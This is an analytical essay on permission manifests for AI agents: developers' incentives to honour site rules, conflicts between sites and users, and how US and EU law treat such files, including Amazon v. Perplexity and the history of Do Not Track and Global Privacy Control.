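Yet publishers are the ones who write rules for AI. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent analysis of large publishers practices and policies* found that 60 of 70 publishers restricted at least one AI crawler. They also treated crawlers differently, with 39 fully blocking GPTBot but only 16 fully blocking OAI-SearchBot, which can bring them readers through OpenAI's search. Publishers are therefore used to writing detailed rules, but a manifest would do least for them. Most of the site owners who might benefit have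 never written a rule about AI, so the company that hosts their shop or supplies their booking software would most likely have to write the first one for them.

A file supplied by a hosting company may not reflect the website owner's wishes. Mehri and colleagues caution that a crawler's name may be in a company's robots.txt because of a template rather than a decision by that company. If a booking platform gave the same manifest to 50,000 hotels, developers might reasonably doubt that a given hotel cared about a given rule.

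### When compliance pays for a developer

Marro and colleagues argue that developers will comply because sites are less likely to block, slow down or test an agent that follows the rules. A developer can also tell customers that its product behaves well. The argument about blocking can be put as a simple comparison. If *p* is the chance that a site blocks an agent that breaks its rules, *q* the chance that it blocks a compliant one, *B* the cost of being blocked, and *V* the value of the forbidden actions, then a developer who cares only about money complies when

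(*p* − *q*) × *B* > *V*

Suppose an assistant earns €2 on each of 10,000 bookings a month with the airline, and a block lasts three months. Being blocked then costs the developer €60,000. Suppose also that travellers like having seats held on several flights while they decide, and that breaking the airline's rule against it brings in an extra €1,500 a month. The developer should comply if doing so lowers the monthly chance of a block by more than 2.5 percentage points. These invented figures show how the answer depends on what the airline does:

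| Situation | Monthly chance of a block for a rule-breaker | For a compliant agent | Expected saving from complying | Better choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airline checks its booking records and leaves compliant agents alone | 6% | 1% | €3,000 | Comply |
| The airline's firewall blocks most agents it notices | 10% | 9% | €600 | Break the rule |
| The rule leaves no trace on the server | 1% | 1% | €0 | Break the rule |

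The airline in the second row is the stricter of the two, but it gives developers less reason to comply because it treats well-behaved agents hardly any better than others. Much of the web works roughly this way today, and agents often get further by disguising themselves than by identifying themselves honestly. The incentive that Marro and colleagues describe appears only once sites treat compliant agents better, which they can't do until they can tell which agents comply.

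The third row covers some of the rules that owners care about most. The airline's server can't detect whether an agent asked the traveller before paying, so the threat of a block can't enforce that rule. The developer has a different reason to comply, which is that a traveller who discovers an unapproved payment of €184 will blame the assistant first. Developers are therefore likely to follow rules that protect the user as well as the site even without checks, but rules that benefit only the site will depend on detection.

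Blocking also has to do the agent's developer real harm. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, found that blocking at the network level protects sites from AI crawlers better than robots.txt does, though it also has limits and relatively few sites use it. A large airline can make *B* substantial by itself. A guesthouse that gives an assistant three bookings a year can't, and would need many other sites to block the same agent for the same reason, perhaps through a shared firewall service.

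Most developers won't make this calculation for each site, and Marro and colleagues put more weight on defaults. Developers generally build agents with ready-made browser drivers and frameworks. If those tools checked manifests by default, developers would have to deliberately turn the check off to ignore them, and a company that did so might have to explain why in public. This seems more promising than the threat of blocking, since a few software projects could get thousands of agents to follow manifests at once.

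But the makers of those frameworks also compete, and developers compare frameworks by how many tasks their agents finish. A framework whose agents stop at every forbidden button will look worse than one whose agents don't. The check would be more likely to stay on if refusals were rare and the agent could usually offer users another way to finish, such as pressing the last button themselves. Marro and colleagues accept that some people will tell agents on their own computers to ignore manifests, whatever the default is.

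### When the site and the user want different things

In most of the airline's rules, the airline and the traveller want roughly the same outcome. A shop could also publish a guideline like this:

```json
{
  "directive": "MUST NOT",
  "description": "Compare our prices with those of other shops."
}
```

If a customer asks an assistant to find the cheapest washing machine, a site's instructions may conflict with that request. Marro and colleagues want agents to weigh the site's instructions against the user's intent, but they don't say which should take priority.

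The shop has a reasonable case for restricting agents that compare prices. It pays for the servers, and these agents may load thousands of product pages and buy nothing. Competitors could use the same agents to track its prices and undercut them. A list of prices also leaves out things the shop may do well, such as delivery and repairs. And if assistants obey only the rules they approve of, the shop can't rely on its manifest and may go back to blocking every agent.

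The customer can argue that anyone may open two shops in two browser tabs and buy from the cheaper one, and that the assistant only saves the effort. The rule does little to protect the shop's servers, which a rate limit would do better, and it mainly keeps the customer from finding a lower price. It would most hurt people who can't easily compare pages themselves, such as a blind customer who shops through an assistant.

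One way to settle this is to limit a site's authority to what happens on its own pages. The assistant compares prices after it has left the shop, so the guideline would not apply. This fits the format, whose guidelines cover how agents behave on a page. The shop could still forbid `read_content` on its prices, and a compliant driver would then keep them from the model. The assistant should tell the customer that this shop doesn't let agents read its prices. Otherwise the customer would think the comparison covered the whole market and wouldn't know to check the shop themselves.

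The shop would then lose sales because of its own rule, which should discourage most shops from making one. The approach would work much less well on dominant shops, because customers would go there anyway, and those are the shops where customers most need comparison.

Another possible test is to let an agent do whatever the site lets people do by hand. This protects price comparison, but it fails when an action does harm only at scale. One traveller who holds seats on two flights while deciding does little damage, but 5,000 assistants that do so routinely could make a half-empty plane look full. So the test also needs to cover what would happen if every user's agent did the same.

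It also helps to ask whom a rule protects. The table applies these ideas to four rules:

| The site's rule | What the user wants | Whom the rule protects | A reasonable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hold seats on several flights | To keep options open | Other travellers and the airline | Follow the rule |
| No more than 100 searches an hour | A quick answer | The server and its other users | Follow the rule and tell the user about the delay |
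| Don't compare prices | The cheapest machine | The shop, at the customer's expense | Compare the prices the agent may read |
| Don't read the prices | The cheapest machine | The shop, at the customer's expense | Don't read them, and tell the customer |

The cases in the last two rows have the same motive but different outcomes. If a developer let agents read forbidden prices whenever the motive seemed selfish, the developer would have to judge every rule on every site, and owners could no longer predict what a compliant agent would do. Applying a site's rules on its own pages, and not beyond them, sacrifices some of the customer's interests but gives both sides rules they can rely on.

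Developers aren't neutral judges of whether a rule is fair either. A developer that earns commission from one shop has a reason to find a rival shop's rules unfair. It could reduce suspicion of bias by publishing, in advance, the kinds of rule its agents won't follow, so that shops know what to expect and customers can take this into account when choosing an assistant.

How an assistant should handle a conflict between a user's instructions and a manifest sometimes depends on the reason for the rule. Suppose a traveller tells the assistant to book any flight to Lisbon under €100 without asking again, but the airline's manifest requires human confirmation before payment. If the airline wants to protect travellers from unwanted purchases, this traveller has arguably already consented and could waive the second question. If it wants to avoid disputed card payments, the traveller can't waive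 the rule for it. A resource rule has no field for its purpose, so the assistant can't tell which reason applies and should ask again.

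## Is a manifest legally binding?

A permission manifest is not legally binding by itself, though a site owner may be able to use one as evidence in a lawsuit. The Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group calls its format, agent-permissions.json, advisory and non-binding. But the A2WF Community Group, which designed another format, writes that existing law, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), treats breaches of machine-readable access policies as evidence of unauthorised access.

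Neither statement is correct as written. The airline could give the file legal force by requiring customers' agents to follow it in its terms of service, although a defendant would certainly quote the designers' term "non-binding" in court. The CFAA doesn't mention machine-readable policies. In the first federal appeal about AI agents under that law, the court ruled against a company that had explicitly banned the agent.

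### What counts as unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US anti-hacking statute. It forbids people to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorization or by going beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and a company can sue if it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

Breaking a site's rules usually isn't enough to violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with permission to use a computer exceed it if they enter parts that are off limits to them, such as restricted files, but not if they use permitted parts for an improper purpose (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). The Court worried that punishing every breach of a computer-use policy would criminalise a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity",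 according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

Suppose a traveller's agent holds seats on several flights, against the airline's guideline. The agent is using a part of the site open to every customer, so the airline would have a weak case under the CFAA. The case would be stronger if the agent had got past a password or a block.

A website's direct refusal can also make access unauthorised. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had given Power Ventures their Facebook logins so that it could collect their messages and contacts in one place. Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, but the company carried on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that access after the letter was unauthorised even though the users had consented, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*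 (2026) recounts. The court added that breaking a site's terms of use doesn't by itself violate the CFAA.

A manifest falls between terms of use and a letter. Like a letter, it states a refusal, and software is likely to read it. But it is addressed to every agent, so the airline would have to show that a particular operator had seen it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. A user-agent string, the line in a request that names the software, would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, but Perplexity declined to give it one. The Assistant kept shopping in customers' password-protected accounts.

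In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* of 31 October 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and of covertly intruding into the Amazon store. It sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet had kept buying for users despite the letter and a technical attempt to block it.

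On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that she found Amazon likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had. Her reasoning closely followed *Power Ventures*. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused the order before it was due to take effect on 17 March, so the ban never applied.

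On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. Their reasoning depended on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Every request to Amazon comes from the user's browser. The digital rights group EFF stressed in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed with Mozilla and others, that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and the judges found this consistent with both companies' accounts.

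Judge Milan Smith's opinion then turned to the text of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). To access a computer is to enter it, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions is not entering. It was therefore the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason, because that law also applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

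The judges thought *Power Ventures* didn't settle the matter, because the court in that case had mostly discussed authorization and had assumed that the company accessed Facebook. They also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If using the Assistant without Amazon's permission were unlawful access, ordinary shoppers could face criminal charges.

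The reasoning is open to challenge because "whoever" includes companies, so Perplexity could be the one accessing Amazon even if its software can't be. When a user asks for a cheap kettle, Perplexity's servers, not the user, determine the clicks. The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the judges had given too little credit to evidence of Perplexity's control, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, had told the court that Perplexity itself accesses a site, and that doing so against a ban on agents violates the CFAA.

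### What the court left undecided

In August, the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, on the evidence so far, and sent the case back to Judge Chesney. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as a tort. Some accounts read the decision more broadly. For example, Rijo (2026) concludes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon can't use federal or California computer-crime law to keep out agents that run on a shopper's own machine.

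The result might also differ for an agent that uses a remote browser, such as ChatGPT agent, because the developer's own machines contact the airline. Ropes & Gray advises developers that this design is more likely to raise problems under the CFAA. The court's emphasis on whose computer sends the request suggests an odd outcome, in which two assistants make the same booking but only one developer risks a lawsuit.

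Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened site owners' ability to set terms for AI agents. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Judge Chesney found that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

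The case considerably weakens the A2WF Community Group's claim. Amazon had told Perplexity directly about its ban, which is better notice than any file can give. Amazon still failed because the court found no access by Perplexity. A siteai.json file can require agents to identify themselves and refuse anonymous ones, which is roughly what Amazon wanted, but publishing one would not have changed who accessed the store. The file would be more useful against an operator whose own servers visit the site. It could help prove that the site had refused permission and, if the server logs show a download of the file, that the operator had the chance to know about the refusal.

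### Who agrees to a contract when an agent reads the terms?

The appeals judges noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Contract law is therefore a more promising route for a site owner, but it requires notice and agreement, neither of which a manifest supplies by itself.

US courts readily enforce terms that a customer accepts by ticking a box, but they are more sceptical of terms that a site only links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a shopper to terms linked near the checkout buttons, because nothing had prompted the shopper to agree. A manifest gives people even less notice than that link did, because hardly anyone will open a JSON file in the `/.well-known/` folder.

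An operator of software may be in a different position. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio repeatedly queried a database of domain names, and each answer came with terms of use. Verio knew the terms but argued that it had never accepted them. A federal appeals court in New York held that it had, by continuing to take the data. An operator whose agents download the airline's manifest before every booking seems to be in a similar situation.

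This gives developers a reason not to fetch the manifest, since a compliant agent creates a record that its developer has read each site's rules. A developer who never fetches the file can claim not to know the rules, at least until the airline sends a letter about them.

It's also unclear who would be agreeing. The agent can't be a party to a contract, but under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract for the person using it even if nobody reviews what it does. The traveller is probably bound, then, by the fare that the agent accepts. It is much less certain that the traveller also accepted every rule in a file that the agent's driver downloaded in the background. Imperial and colleagues describe both terms of service and robots.txt as legally binding contracts, but calling robots.txt a contract presupposes that someone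 agreed to it.

The airline can avoid much of this difficulty by using the customer account. When travellers sign up, they could tick a box to accept terms that include this sentence:

```
Any AI agent you use on this site must follow the rules in
https://air.example/.well-known/agent-permissions.json.
```

The manifest would then set out the details of a promise the traveller has actually made. In siteai.json, a field called `termsUrl` links the policy to the terms. The agent-permissions.json schema has no such field and does not allow extra ones, so the terms have to link to the file instead. The airline should also keep dated copies of the manifest, because it would need to prove which rules applied on the day of a booking.

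Amazon now relies on a similar argument. In September it blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent can't see their passwords.

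A website can win a contract claim even when its computer-access claim fails. LinkedIn couldn't stop the data company hiQ under the CFAA, because the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public pages is not access without authorization. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

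But hiQ was a business that scraped for its own purposes. If the airline's contract is with the traveller, the airline would have to sue its own customer over a held seat or, more realistically, close the customer's account. The developer may never have agreed to any terms. In a comment on McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman points to a 2007 case that might help site owners. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying up scarce seats, even though, as Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves. Goldman wonders whether Amazon might likewise beat Perplexity on other grounds.

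Goldman also sees a danger in strong contractual bans. If a site can bind people through terms they haven't read, they may have to check whether they're allowed to visit each service they use. A manifest could make that easier because software can check it, but only if the traveller's assistant reads the file and reports what it finds.

Agents that don't log in are harder to bind by contract. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not prohibit a company from scraping public pages while logged out. The airline's flight search is also public, so its limit on searches would have less legal support than its rules for bookings.

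A developer can also create an obligation by making a public promise, because US consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive customers about their products. If a developer advertised that its assistant always honours manifests and then let the assistant pay without the required approval, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the advertisement as deceptive. This obligation would protect the traveller more directly than the airline, and it applies only to developers who claim to comply.

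### Is robots.txt a lock?

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) separately forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if, in its ordinary operation, it requires information or a process authorised by the copyright owner before anyone can reach the work. A password on a newspaper's archive is one example.

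The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had violated this section by ignoring robots.txt. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed that claim. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. An agent can ignore robots.txt without bypassing a technical barrier, and it can do the same with a manifest that forbids `read_content` on an article.

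An older decision, *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), complicates this. A federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that robots.txt was a technical protection measure in that case, but warned that it would not always be one. The Internet Archive had programmed its website to read the file and withhold old pages accordingly, so the file controlled what visitors could see there. A fault in the archive's system had let some pages through, and the court held that the law firm that viewed them had not circumvented the measure.

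A publisher might make the same argument against a user who disabled the manifest check in an agent's driver to copy a protected article, claiming that the user had broken a working lock. The argument is speculative, because the lock would belong to the agent's developer and sit on the user's own computer. Even if it succeeded, it wouldn't cover the airline's payment button, since clicking a button doesn't give access to a copyrighted work.

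A manifest would matter less in most copyright cases. If an agent got past a paywall, the manifest could help show that the owner had not permitted the access.

### The position in the European Union

EU law gives some machine-readable statements direct legal effect, but only for copying. Under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining (analysis by computer) unless the owner has reserved that right. For public web pages, the directive treats a machine-readable statement as the appropriate way to reserve the right. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

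The form in which a website states its restrictions can decide a case. In December 2025, the higher regional court in Hamburg ruled on a photographer's claim against LAION, which compiles image collections for AI training. A photo agency's website had banned automated programs in its written terms, but the court held that this was not a machine-readable reservation of rights by the technical standards of 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture. A suitable file might have met the requirement.

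The reservation right doesn't cover bookings, so a European airline would again need a contract to control them. Ryanair made visitors tick a box to accept terms that banned automated extraction of its flight data for commercial purposes. PR Aviation, which ran a price comparison site, collected the data anyway. In 2015, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that EU database law doesn't stop a site from imposing such limits by contract when neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects the data. Whether the terms are valid then depends on national contract law. A site whose manifest nobody has accepted would have no equivalent of Ryanair's ticked box.

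The A2WF Community Group also presents siteai.json as support for obligations under the AI Act, including human oversight and transparency, but this claim is loose too. The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a travel assistant wouldn't normally be one. Its transparency rule requires AI systems to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, but it doesn't require an agent to identify itself to an airline's server. A site can ask for that in a policy file, but naming a field after the Act doesn't make the request a legal duty under EU law.

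### From Do Not Track to Global Privacy Control

Two browser settings that are technically almost the same show how much a law can change the effect of a short signal. Both let people ask websites for more privacy by adding one line to each request.

| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| Line in the request | `DNT: 1` | `Sec-GPC: 1` |
| Introduced in browsers | Around 2011 | 2020 |
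| What it asks | Not to track the user, with no agreed definition | Not to sell or share the user's personal data |
| Duty to obey | None in US law | Yes, for businesses covered by privacy laws in California, Colorado and some other states |
| Outcome | Most sites ignored it | Regulators have penalised companies for ignoring it |

Advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups spent years in a W3C working group trying to agree on what Do Not Track should mean. Advertisers had little reason to compromise, particularly after Microsoft turned on the setting by default in 2012, which let them argue that it no longer expressed a user's choice. W3C closed the group in January 2019.

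California passed a law about Do Not Track in 2013, but it only required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal. A site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal, so a statute that mentions a signal isn't enough to make it binding.

Global Privacy Control was based on a legal right. California's privacy act, in force since January 2020, lets residents tell businesses to stop selling their data, and the state's regulations require businesses to accept a browser signal as such a request. The act supplied a definition, so the signal's designers didn't have to persuade advertisers to agree on one. The act also identified who had to obey and gave the state's attorney general power to enforce it.

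Enforcement still mattered. In August 2022, more than two years after the law took effect, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle the attorney general's allegations, including that it had ignored the signal. From January 2027, another California law will require browsers to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal, so people won't need a special browser or extension.

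Much as with Do Not Track, no law currently specifically requires developers to follow a manifest, and some of its terms have no settled meaning. For example, it is unclear whether pressing Enter in a form counts as `click_element` or `submit_form`. Ropes & Gray reports growing interest in federal and state legislation on AI agents. But legislators couldn't simply copy the model used for privacy signals, because Global Privacy Control carries one request from a person to a business, while a manifest may contain dozens of rules that a business sets for the software a person has chosen.

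If a law made all manifests binding, a shop could legally forbid assistants to read its prices. A narrower law could require agents to get a person's approval before paying on sites that request it. When an agent books a flight, for example, this rule would protect the traveller as well as the airline. The agent's developer would have to keep a record of each approval as proof.
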